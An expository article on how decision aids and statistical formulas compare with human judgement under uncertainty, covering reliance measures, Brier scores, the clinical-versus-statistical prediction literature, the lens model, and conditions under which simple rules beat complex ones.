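# When computer decision aids help human judgement under uncertainty, and when people over-trust them

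## Decision aids, and how their help and harm are measured

A decision aid is a formula, a statistical model or an AI system that gives a person a prediction or recommendation before they decide. The person makes the final decision and may override the aid. Psychologists have compared such aids with expert judgement since the 1950s, and have often found that a simple formula predicts better than the expert. Researchers later studied whether people working with an aid follow its good advice, and whether they also follow its bad advice.

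Decision aids come in many forms. At a bail hearing, a judge may receive a risk score with a recommendation to release the arrested person or to demand a cash deposit. In breast cancer screening, software marks a mammogram as suspicious or clear, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. A doctor unsure of a diagnosis may type the patient's symptoms into a language model (an AI system that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) and read its list of likely diagnoses before settling on one.

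None of these people can look up the right answer. They are making judgements under uncertainty, which means the outcome is unknown at the time and the available information only makes some outcomes more likely than others. A good judgement can therefore turn out wrong. A doctor who weighs all the available information and sends home patients with a 2% risk of a heart attack will still be wrong about two in every hundred of them, and a careless colleague will often be right by luck. Because one case is poor evidence about a doctor or an aid, researchers count results over many cases.

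### Cues, criteria and scores

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of a bail score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A cue is a piece of information about a case used to predict the outcome. The score uses nine cues drawn from age and criminal history, and does not use race or gender. The criterion is the recorded outcome that a judgement or model tries to predict. The score has three criteria: failure to appear in court, a new crime, and a new violent crime.

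An unreported crime counts as no crime in the data. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved after release on a signature alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

The simplest score for a judge or an aid is accuracy, the number of correct decisions divided by the number of decisions. Many aids state probabilities, however, and accuracy treats a confident error and a hesitant one alike. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases to which a well-calibrated aid gives 70%, about 70% come true. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

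Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have a disease. An aid that gives every patient a 50% chance of disease is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another aid gives 90% to 50 patients, of whom 45 are ill, and 10% to the other 50, of whom 5 are ill. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it mostly separates the ill from the healthy, and its Brier score is 0.09. If the manufacturer rounded these figures to 100% and 0%, accuracy would stay at 90% but the Brier score would rise to 0.10. The rounding would also mislead the doctor, because 100%, unlike 90%, implies that a second look is unnecessary.

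### One hundred cases

These scores measure the aid alone, but whether it helps or harms also depends on the person using it. In a hypothetical example, a person and an aid judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Working alone, the person gets 70 right and the aid gets 80 right.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 58 | 12 |
| Person wrong | 22 | 8 |

The person writes down a first judgement, then sees the aid's answer and may switch to it. Because there are only two possible answers, the first judgement and the aid's answer agree in 66 cases (58 where both are right and 8 where both are wrong) and disagree in 34.

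In the 22 cases where only the aid is right, the person switches 16 times. The other 6 times show under-reliance, which means rejecting the aid when it is right. In the 12 cases where only the person is right, the person switches 5 times. Those 5 switches show over-reliance, which means following the aid when it is wrong. The person ends with 58 + 16 + 7 = 81 right.

A result of 81 beats the person's own 70, so it counts as augmentation, which means the person and aid together do better than the person alone. It also narrowly beats the aid's 80, so it counts as synergy, which means they do better together than either does alone. With 9 wrong switches instead of 5, the total falls to 58 + 16 + 3 = 77. That is still augmentation but no longer synergy, and anyone who cared only about accuracy would do better to use the aid's answers unaltered.

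The gain over the person alone (augmentation) equals the right switches minus the wrong ones, which is 16 − 5 = 11 in the better outcome and 16 − 9 = 7 in the worse. The gain over the aid alone (synergy) equals the justified overrides minus the unjustified ones, which is 7 − 6 = 1 in the better outcome and 3 − 6 = −3 in the worse. Augmentation is therefore fairly easy to get from a good aid, but synergy requires the person to be right more often than wrong when overriding it.

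### Why agreement does not show over-trust

When the person ends with 81 right, the final answers match the aid's in 87 cases. The person and the aid already agreed in 66 cases before the person saw any advice, so the 87 matches alone don't show blind trust.

Real decisions show the same pattern. In the Dane County trial, the judge received the score at randomly chosen hearings. In interim data from about 1,900 hearings, the judge's decision matched the score's recommendation about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen the score and 75.5% of the time when the judge had. Seeing the score therefore raised agreement by between five and six percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no change in the judge's error rate.

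A rate of agreement also does not show which advice people follow. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give an example with ten yes-or-no decisions and an aid that is right in seven. A person follows seven of the ten recommendations and overrides three. If all three overrides fall on the aid's errors, every final decision is correct. The share of correct decisions falls to 80% if two do, 60% if one does, and 40% if none does. A person who could not tell good recommendations from bad, and followed 70% of them at random, would average 58%, compared with 70% for following them all.

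Trust is distinct from both agreement and reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. Over-trust, strictly speaking, is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Questionnaires can measure that attitude, but they cannot show whether anyone acted on it.

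### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when people follow the aid where it is right and reject it where it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) noted that the literature had no settled definition, and that is still the position. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views in use. Ten experiments took the traditional view, which compares the aid's advice with the final decision. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also requires the person's first judgement. Two took the dominance view, which concerns whether the aid's pull on the person does good or harm. Applied to the 100 cases with 81 right, the three views give these labels:

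| First judgement | Aid | Final decision | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 58 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 16 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 6 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
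| right | wrong | right | 7 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 5 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 8 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

The reported rate of over-reliance depends heavily on this choice. On the traditional view, the person follows wrong advice in 13 of the 20 cases where the aid errs, a rate of 65%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 8 cases in which the person had already made the same mistake unaided, because the aid only confirmed it. That leaves 5 of 12, or 42%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for over-reliance that divides the same 5 by all 34 cases in which the person and the aid initially disagreed, which gives 15%. Comparing two published rates of over-reliance therefore requires checking what each study divided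 by.

The appropriateness view leaves out confirmed mistakes, so it does not count the harm that wrong advice may do by matching a wrong first judgement and ending a search that would otherwise have gone on. It does separate two abilities that a single rate would combine. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches from a wrong first answer to the aid's right one, here 16 of 22, or 73%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice, here 7 of 12, or 58%. Someone who ignored the aid would score 0% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance.

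Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among the 100 participants who received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. Under-reliance was the larger problem in this group. But the researchers chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, so the figures may not apply to an aid that is usually right.

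Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the case-by-case definition can lead to contradictions. For example, the outcome with 77 right contains 9 cases of over-reliance and 6 of under-reliance, so the person seems to follow the aid too much. Yet following it every time would have given 80 right, which suggests that the person follows it too little.

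Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by separating how often people follow the aid from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the aid, here 25 of 34. If the available information allowed perfect choices, the best level would be 22 of 34, for a total of 92 right. A person who followed the aid 25 times but otherwise chose perfectly would get 89 right. The actual total is 77, which is 15 below the best. Following the aid too often accounts for 3 of those 15 cases, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 12. A warning to trust the aid less would therefore not address most of the loss. Guo and colleagues' actual benchmark is lower than 92, because it assumes a rational decision-maker who has the case information and both recommendations but does not know the outcome.

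Guo and colleagues' approach also suits uncertainty better because it measures the loss in expected payoff. A choice between two almost equally reliable answers therefore adds little to the measured loss, whichever answer turns out to be right. Under the case-by-case definition, someone who follows a highly reliable aid for good reason is counted as over-relying every time the aid happens to be wrong.

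When a judgement is a number rather than a yes-or-no answer, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer toward the aid's. It is the distance the person moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A doctor who puts a risk at 40%, sees an aid's estimate of 60% and settles on 45% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how good the doctor's and the aid's estimates were.

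All of these measures have been studied little in professional work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. The measures also require a known right answer, and there is often none for a language model's output.

### Why a study needs three measurements

To tell synergy from augmentation, a study must measure the person alone, the aid alone, and both together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows why all three are needed. It used the same design on different tasks, with an aid that was 73% accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the aid, which was still less accurate than the aid alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, which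 was more accurate than either the people or the aid alone.

The aid raised scores by 14 points in the hotel task and 9 in the bird task, but the bird task looks like the greater success once the aid's own score is included. The bird-watchers and their aid scored higher together than either did alone, whereas the hotel reviewers would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. Most studies leave out the aid's own score. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI, and only 171 of them included a measurement of the AI alone.

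Researchers can measure how people judge without the aid in two ways. The first is to ask each person for a judgement before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review did. This shows who changed their answer after seeing the advice, but Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real workplaces have no such step. The second is to compare separate groups with and without the aid. This is closer to practice and gives totals for each group, but it doesn't show what each person in the aided group would have decided without the aid.

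The aid alone is usually simple to measure, by comparing its recommendations with the recorded outcomes. At bail hearings the selective labels problem prevents this, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate limits on the difference in errors between the score alone and the judge. The limits were narrow enough to show that, for failure to appear and for new violent crime, the score alone made significantly more errors than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. A judge who always followed the score would therefore have made worse decisions. In particular, the score tended to recommend cash bail for people who would not have offended after release on a signature.

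## Why a formula often predicts better than an expert

In the Dane County trial, the bail score on its own made more errors than the judge. But most comparisons of formulas with experts have favoured the formula, starting with one about a similar decision. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would offend again after release. He chose 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and previous offences. He gave each man one point for every factor in his favour and added up the points.

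This count separated the men well at the two ends of the scale. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but accounts of their accuracy differ. Recht gives figures for two psychiatrists, whose predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time and whose predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's count, with a cut-off at ten favourable factors, was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% when it predicted failure. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) mentions three psychiatrists and concludes that they were slightly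 better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many men undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

### From Meehl's book to the meta-analyses

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected comparisons of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared clinical prediction, a specialist's informal judgement, with statistical prediction, which applies a fixed rule based on how often each outcome followed in past cases. He asked only which method predicts better when both have the same information about a case and a short list of possible outcomes. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and he allowed the rule to use their observations.

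About 20 such studies existed by 1954. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. (Meehl had first scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have counted as a tie.)

In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. They interviewed each student and read aptitude tests, a personality inventory and an eight-page form covering topics such as hobbies and siblings. Sarbin's equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

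In a 1941 study, Wittman tested her scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale combined 30 items from the patient's history and psychiatric examination. Many were impressions that psychiatrists form anyway, such as whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. Since much of the scale's input was psychiatric opinion, it probably did better because of how it combined those opinions.

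*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), one of several later meta-analyses, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, predicting outcomes that ranged from medical diagnoses to parole violations and bankruptcies. A study counted as favouring the formula or the clinician only if the difference in accuracy was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By this standard, 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 showed no clear difference and 8 favoured the clinician. Grove and Meehl's earlier tally of the same studies was 64, 64 and 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

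Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, compared formulas only with mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research and concluded that the formulas were somewhat more accurate overall. In the 48 comparisons from the most rigorous studies, the formulas were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that the formula did better than the clinician in 52% of those comparisons, about equally well in 38% and worse in 10%.

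The advantage is therefore consistent but modest, and in nearly half of the studies it was too small to matter. Grove and Meehl would also count these ties in the formula's favour, because a formula usually costs less to use. Lower cost is a reason to prefer formulas, but not evidence that they predict better.

In most of the 136 studies, the clinician had all the information that went into the formula and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinician. The extra information seems to have helped little. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, and experienced clinicians did hardly better against the formula than novices. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which clinicians reliably won, but found nothing obvious in common among the eight studies where clinicians did better. They attribute those eight results to chance and to the clinicians'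 extra information.

A doctor and a formula can also differ in their share of correct answers simply because they use different cut-offs. A doctor who orders a scan at the slightest suspicion will miss fewer illnesses than a formula with a strict cut-off, but will raise more false alarms, even if the two are equally good at telling the ill from the healthy. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences it found between doctors and diagnostic rules mainly to such cut-offs, and concludes that the better choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Research on why formulas predict better mostly avoids this problem by using correlations, which compare whole rankings of cases and need no cut-off.

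### The lens model equation

Clinicians in these studies usually had at least as much information as the formula used, so the difference in accuracy probably comes from how people combine information. Psychologists study this with Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person can't observe an outcome directly and has to judge it from a set of cues.

Researchers fit two weighted sums to the same cues. One predicts the criterion. The other predicts the judge's own judgements, and is known as a model of the judge. For parole, the first would show how strongly previous offences go with reoffending, and the second how strongly they influence the psychiatrist. The lens model equation connects the two:

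r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

Every term is a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the criterion.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the model of the judge.
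- G is the match between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above 0 if the judge picks up something real that a weighted sum of these cues misses.

For example, a judge with G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.6, Rₛ = 0.7 and C = 0 has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. A model of that judge uses the same weights but applies them identically every time, so Rₛ becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The best linear formula also has perfect weights and reaches 0.60. Inconsistency therefore accounts for 0.16 of the 0.22 gap between the judge and the best formula, and imperfect weights for only 0.06.

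A judge can make up for inconsistency by noticing things that the weighted sum leaves out, such as two symptoms that are alarming only when they occur together. In this example, C would have to be about 0.28 for the judge to predict as well as the model of the judge, and about 0.39 for the judge to predict as well as the best formula.

Rₛ can be low because the judge gives different answers to the same case on different days, or because the judge reliably follows a rule too complicated for a weighted sum to capture. A complicated rule that works will raise C and random variation will not, so the size of C in practice helps to tell them apart.

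### Replacing experts with models of themselves

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, measured these quantities for 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist used the 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Psychologists who used the questionnaire believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, which a simple sum would miss. If so, the task should have favoured human judges.

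Goldberg built a model for each psychologist from that person's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions 0.31. The best psychologist reached 0.39. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, and the best-fitting weighted sum reached 0.46. The models kept their advantage when Goldberg built them on some patients and tested them on others.

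In Goldberg's data, C averaged 0.08, so the psychologists did pick up something the weighted sums missed, and this added nearly 0.05 to their accuracy. But their inconsistency lowered it by about 0.07. They were partly right about patterns, but applying their own weights consistently would have helped them more than the patterns did.

Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings for each patient. This average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of it only 0.33. Averaging had cancelled out most of the random variation between judgements, which left a model little to improve. This supports inconsistency as the explanation. A panel of experts can therefore get the same benefit without a formula, but many people must judge every case. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) also consider random variation in human judgement the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's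 result.

The same pattern appears across many tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model results for 259 task environments from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 environments.) The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the accuracy of the models of the judges averaged 0.64. The judges' consistency averaged 0.80, and the match between their weights and the correct weights averaged 0.81. The match was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, which suggests that people find it harder to weigh many cues at once.

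C averaged only 0.05, but this figure probably understates what people can notice outside the laboratory. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was 0 for the many experimental papers that didn't report it. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where researchers supplied the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that the judges were using information missing from the researchers' models.

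The averages are also open to question. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and similar flaws, which may have distorted their estimates of how much accuracy varies between studies and why.

### Equal weights and random weights

Goldberg's result seems to imply that experts have sound weights but apply them inconsistently. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of that idea. If a judge's weights contain real expertise, a model that uses them should predict better than a model with random weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan took five existing studies and built 10,000 random models for each. They put all the cues on a common scale and chose the size of each weight at random, but they set its sign so that the cue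 counted in the right direction. Higher test scores, for example, always raised the predicted grade.

The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the criterion. "Fitted weights" were estimated on some cases and tested on others. "Best weights" are the best anyone could have chosen with hindsight.

| Prediction | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Best weights |
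|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

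On average, the random models did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than the models of the judges in all five studies. The judges' weights therefore added little beyond the direction in which each cue pointed.

Weights matter little because quite different weights produce similar rankings. Suppose one admissions officer counts test scores twice as heavily as grades and another does the reverse. Even if scores and grades are uncorrelated, the two officers' totals will correlate at 0.80. If the cues are positively correlated, as they often are, the correlation between the totals will be even higher.

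Equal weights can even predict better than fitted ones when data are scarce, because weights estimated from a few cases partly reflect chance patterns in those cases. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. Equal weights predicted better in the Illinois studies, which had 9 students per cue (90 students and 10 cues), while fitted weights were clearly better in the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients per cue.

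A formula needs people to decide which cues to include, whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and how to record it. Dawes thinks people are good at this but bad at combining the cues, partly because the cues come in units that are hard to compare. Few people could say, for example, whether 70 extra points on an entrance exam should make up for a grade average of 3.3 instead of 3.7.

A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn illustrates how experts and a formula can divide the work. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But a statistical model based on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

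Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges beat the judges. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling several ratios that had a few extreme values, and 72% of the models then beat the officers they were built on. Whether the models beat the officers therefore depended on how the ratios were prepared. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

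In Goldberg's study, only 5 of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights, and none did better than the best-fitting formula. In Libby's study, only 9 of the 43 loan officers beat the single ratio. These individual scores help answer critics who said the studies had used the wrong experts, since average scores could hide a few outstanding judges.

The table also shows that a formula can beat an expert and still predict poorly. In the Oregon study, a university admissions committee's ratings of applicants to a graduate programme correlated only 0.19 with how the faculty later judged the students. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for this figure. The committee had also admitted all of them, which may make its ratings look worse than they were. When a dean heard that a formula could reach about 0.4, he replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that the formula accounted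 for 16% of the variation between students and the committee for 4%, and that much of the rest might be unpredictable by any method.

### Why scoring by averages favours a rule

The lens model explains the formula's advantage by how people make judgements. Recht argues that the advantage comes from how researchers score predictions, because a statistical rule wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to score by average performance.

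Suppose that each case comes with a record, such as a list of answers to 21 yes-or-no questions, and that the outcome is either 1 (the person reoffends) or 0 (the person does not). The record is all that anyone knows about the case, so cases with identical records must get the same prediction. Take one group of people with identical records, and let q be the share who reoffend. If the prediction for the group is p, a share q of its members have a squared error of (1 − p)², and the remaining 1 − q have a squared error of p². The group's Brier score is therefore

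q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), doesn't depend on the prediction, so nobody can reduce it without more information. The term (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so the best prediction for the group is its own rate of reoffending. This is true of every group, so predicting each group's own rate also gives the best average score over all cases. The best prediction can differ under other scoring methods. If only accuracy counts, for example, it is whichever outcome is more common in the group. But it still depends only on the group's rate and the scoring method.

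Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 reoffend. A rule that gives everyone a 30% chance of reoffending has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A psychologist gives half of them a 10% chance and the other half 50%, but cannot really tell them apart, so 15 people reoffend in each half. The psychologist's average prediction is also 30%, but the score is 0.25. The variation in the predictions adds 0.04 to the score because it is unrelated to who reoffends. This is the same loss from inconsistency that Goldberg found, derived here without any assumption about psychology.

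Recht's proof applies to a rule based on the true rates for the cases on which it will be scored. In practice, these rates have to be estimated from past cases, which works only if future cases resemble past ones. There are also rarely enough past cases to estimate a rate for every combination of factors. Burgess had records for 3,000 men, but his 21 factors allow more than two million combinations, so almost all of them contained no men. He therefore grouped the men by their number of favourable factors, which reduced the number of groups to 22. Every practical formula makes some simplification of this kind, and a formula with a bad one can predict less accurately than a good clinician. The proof explains why a statistical rule should be hard to beat, but only comparisons with real clinicians can show whether a particular formula predicts better than they do.

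### Is the comparison rigged?

Recht himself calls the contest "a rigged game". The outcomes must come from a short list, the information must be in a form that a machine can read, and only the average counts. Recht's term for the result is metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of score already settles which procedure is best. (The range of usable information has grown since Meehl's time, and Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records.)

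An older form of the objection is that averages do not apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. In his view, that person's chance is either 100% or zero, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill pointed out in 1952 that this argument would also undermine clinical judgement, because if every patient is unique, a doctor cannot learn from earlier patients.

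A better version of the objection is that, even if we judge predictions by their average accuracy, cases with identical records can differ, and a clinician may notice something the record omits. If so, one of the assumptions in Recht's derivation fails, and the clinician can predict better than the formula. Suppose the psychologist who gave 10% to half of the 100 people and 50% to the other half could tell them apart, so that 5 people reoffended in the first half and 25 in the second. The psychologist's Brier score would be 0.17, better than the rule's 0.21.

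Meehl accepted that clinicians may have such insights. He replied that once an insight leads to a definite prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially". If a clinician says that this patient is different, or that this time he feels surer, someone can count how often he is right when he says so. Meehl's advice is to ignore the clinician unless he is right more often than the formula, in which case his judgement deserves weight and can even become a new cue in the formula.

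This reply is convincing for prediction, because anyone who claims to predict better by insight is claiming to be right more often, and researchers can count how often they are right. The comparisons in the meta-analyses were also less rigged than Recht's derivation suggests. Most of the clinicians had information that the formula lacked, which gave them a chance to show insight of this kind, but they rarely did clearly better. Total scores cannot answer the narrower question of whether people with long experience can recognise the particular cases in which a formula is about to fail.

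Meehl's reply does not address objections to what the contest measures. Recht points out that a doctor or a judge often considers benefits that recorded outcomes don't capture, and that the people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. A parole board might release a man partly so that he can look after his children, and reoffending data can't show whether that was right. The board therefore has a reason not to decide on the prediction alone, but this is no reason to think it would predict reoffending better than the formula.

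Counting also requires records, and few professionals keep them. Dawes thought experts overrate their predictions partly because they remember the successes and partly because some predictions are self-fulfilling. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may serve it less attentively, receive a small tip and conclude he is a good judge of customers. Dawes recommended that clinicians write down their predictions about patients in advance, so they could not forget the failures.

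## Conditions under which a model can be relied on

Records of past predictions show how well a formula did on past cases. Anyone who wants to rely on it for the next case also needs grounds for thinking that the next case will be similar. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out such grounds in their 2009 paper, although they came from opposite camps. Kahneman had spent much of his career on the errors of intuition, and Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition served them well. Kahneman and Klein agree that an algorithm needs five conditions:

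- an adequate list of variables
- a criterion that people can measure reliably
- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost
- little chance that changes in the world will make the algorithm obsolete

The conditions on the list of variables and the body of cases require a structured problem, with fixed cues and a small set of answers. The conditions on the criterion and the cost require a conclusion that is clear enough to check and worth acting on. The last condition requires a stable relation between the data and the outcome.

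### Is the relation between data and outcome stable?

The validity of an environment is how strongly and stably the available cues relate to the outcome. Kahneman and Klein consider validity fairly high in firefighting and medicine. For example, there are probably early signs that a burning building will collapse. They consider validity close to zero for predicting the future price of a single share, because traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict it. Outcomes can still be uncertain when validity is high. A good poker player can tell good bets from bad ones but still loses many hands.

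The validity of an environment is often hard to know in advance. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, it was not obvious how accurate they would be. Fifteen years later, it was clear that the experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment rather than the experts, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

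A model's validity can also change over time. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy fades, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades.

According to the stable-world principle in *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023), complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. The clearest case is what decision theorists call a small world, such as a lottery, in which someone could list every possible future and its consequences. In a large world, that list is incomplete or changes unexpectedly. Computers beat the best players at chess, which has fixed rules. But a defendant awaiting trial may lose a job, fall ill or move in with a relative, and no list covers everything that might matter. Gigerenzer argues that simple algorithms with a few cues typically do as well as complex ones at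 making predictions about people.

### Why a simple rule can beat a complex one

The avoidable part of a group's Brier score is (p − q)², the squared gap between the prediction p and the group's true rate q. In practice p comes from a sample of past cases, and a different sample would have given a different p. Averaged over all the samples that might have come up, the squared gap has two parts:

average of (p − q)² = (p̄ − q)² + average of (p − p̄)²

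Here p̄ is the average prediction over the samples. The first part is the squared bias, an error that remains whichever sample is used, because the model leaves something out or is out of date. The second part is the variance, which comes from chance patterns in the sample. Adding detail to a model usually lowers its bias and raises its variance, which statisticians call the bias-variance trade-off.

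Suppose that 25% of released prisoners with a job offer reoffend, compared with 35% of those without one, and that the two groups are equally large. A simple rule ignores job offers and predicts the overall past rate for everyone. A more complex rule predicts each group's own past rate. With 20 past cases from each group, the average squared gap between the predicted and true rates is 0.0077 for the simple rule and 0.0104 for the complex one, so the simple rule is more accurate even though it ignores a real difference. With 100 cases from each group, the figures are 0.0035 and 0.0021, and the complex rule is more accurate. The two rules are equally accurate at about 42 cases per group. Equal weights can likewise beat fitted weights on small samples, because estimates from few cases are imprecise.

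More old data will not correct the complex rule if the world changes. If a new employment programme removes the difference between the groups and both now reoffend at a rate of 30%, even perfect estimates of the old group rates are wrong by five percentage points, while the overall rate is exactly right. But if both groups' rates instead rose by ten points, both the simple and complex rules would be out of date, and only newer data would help.

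Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of doctor visits due to flu from people's Google searches. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries, and later used about 160. Gigerenzer and three colleagues compared its estimates with those of a rule that repeats the most recent week's figure. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule was wrong by 9% on average and Google Flu Trends by 20%. The rule doesn't rely on old seasonal patterns, which a new strain of flu can disrupt. Its estimates also have little variance, because one week's figure covers a great many doctor visits.

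Gigerenzer helped to design this test of his own idea, but other researchers have used the same rule as a benchmark. In one comparison, none of four more complex models beat it when forecasting one or two weeks ahead. A neural network predicted best at three or four weeks ahead, which suggests that the most recent figure is a good guide only for short-range forecasts.

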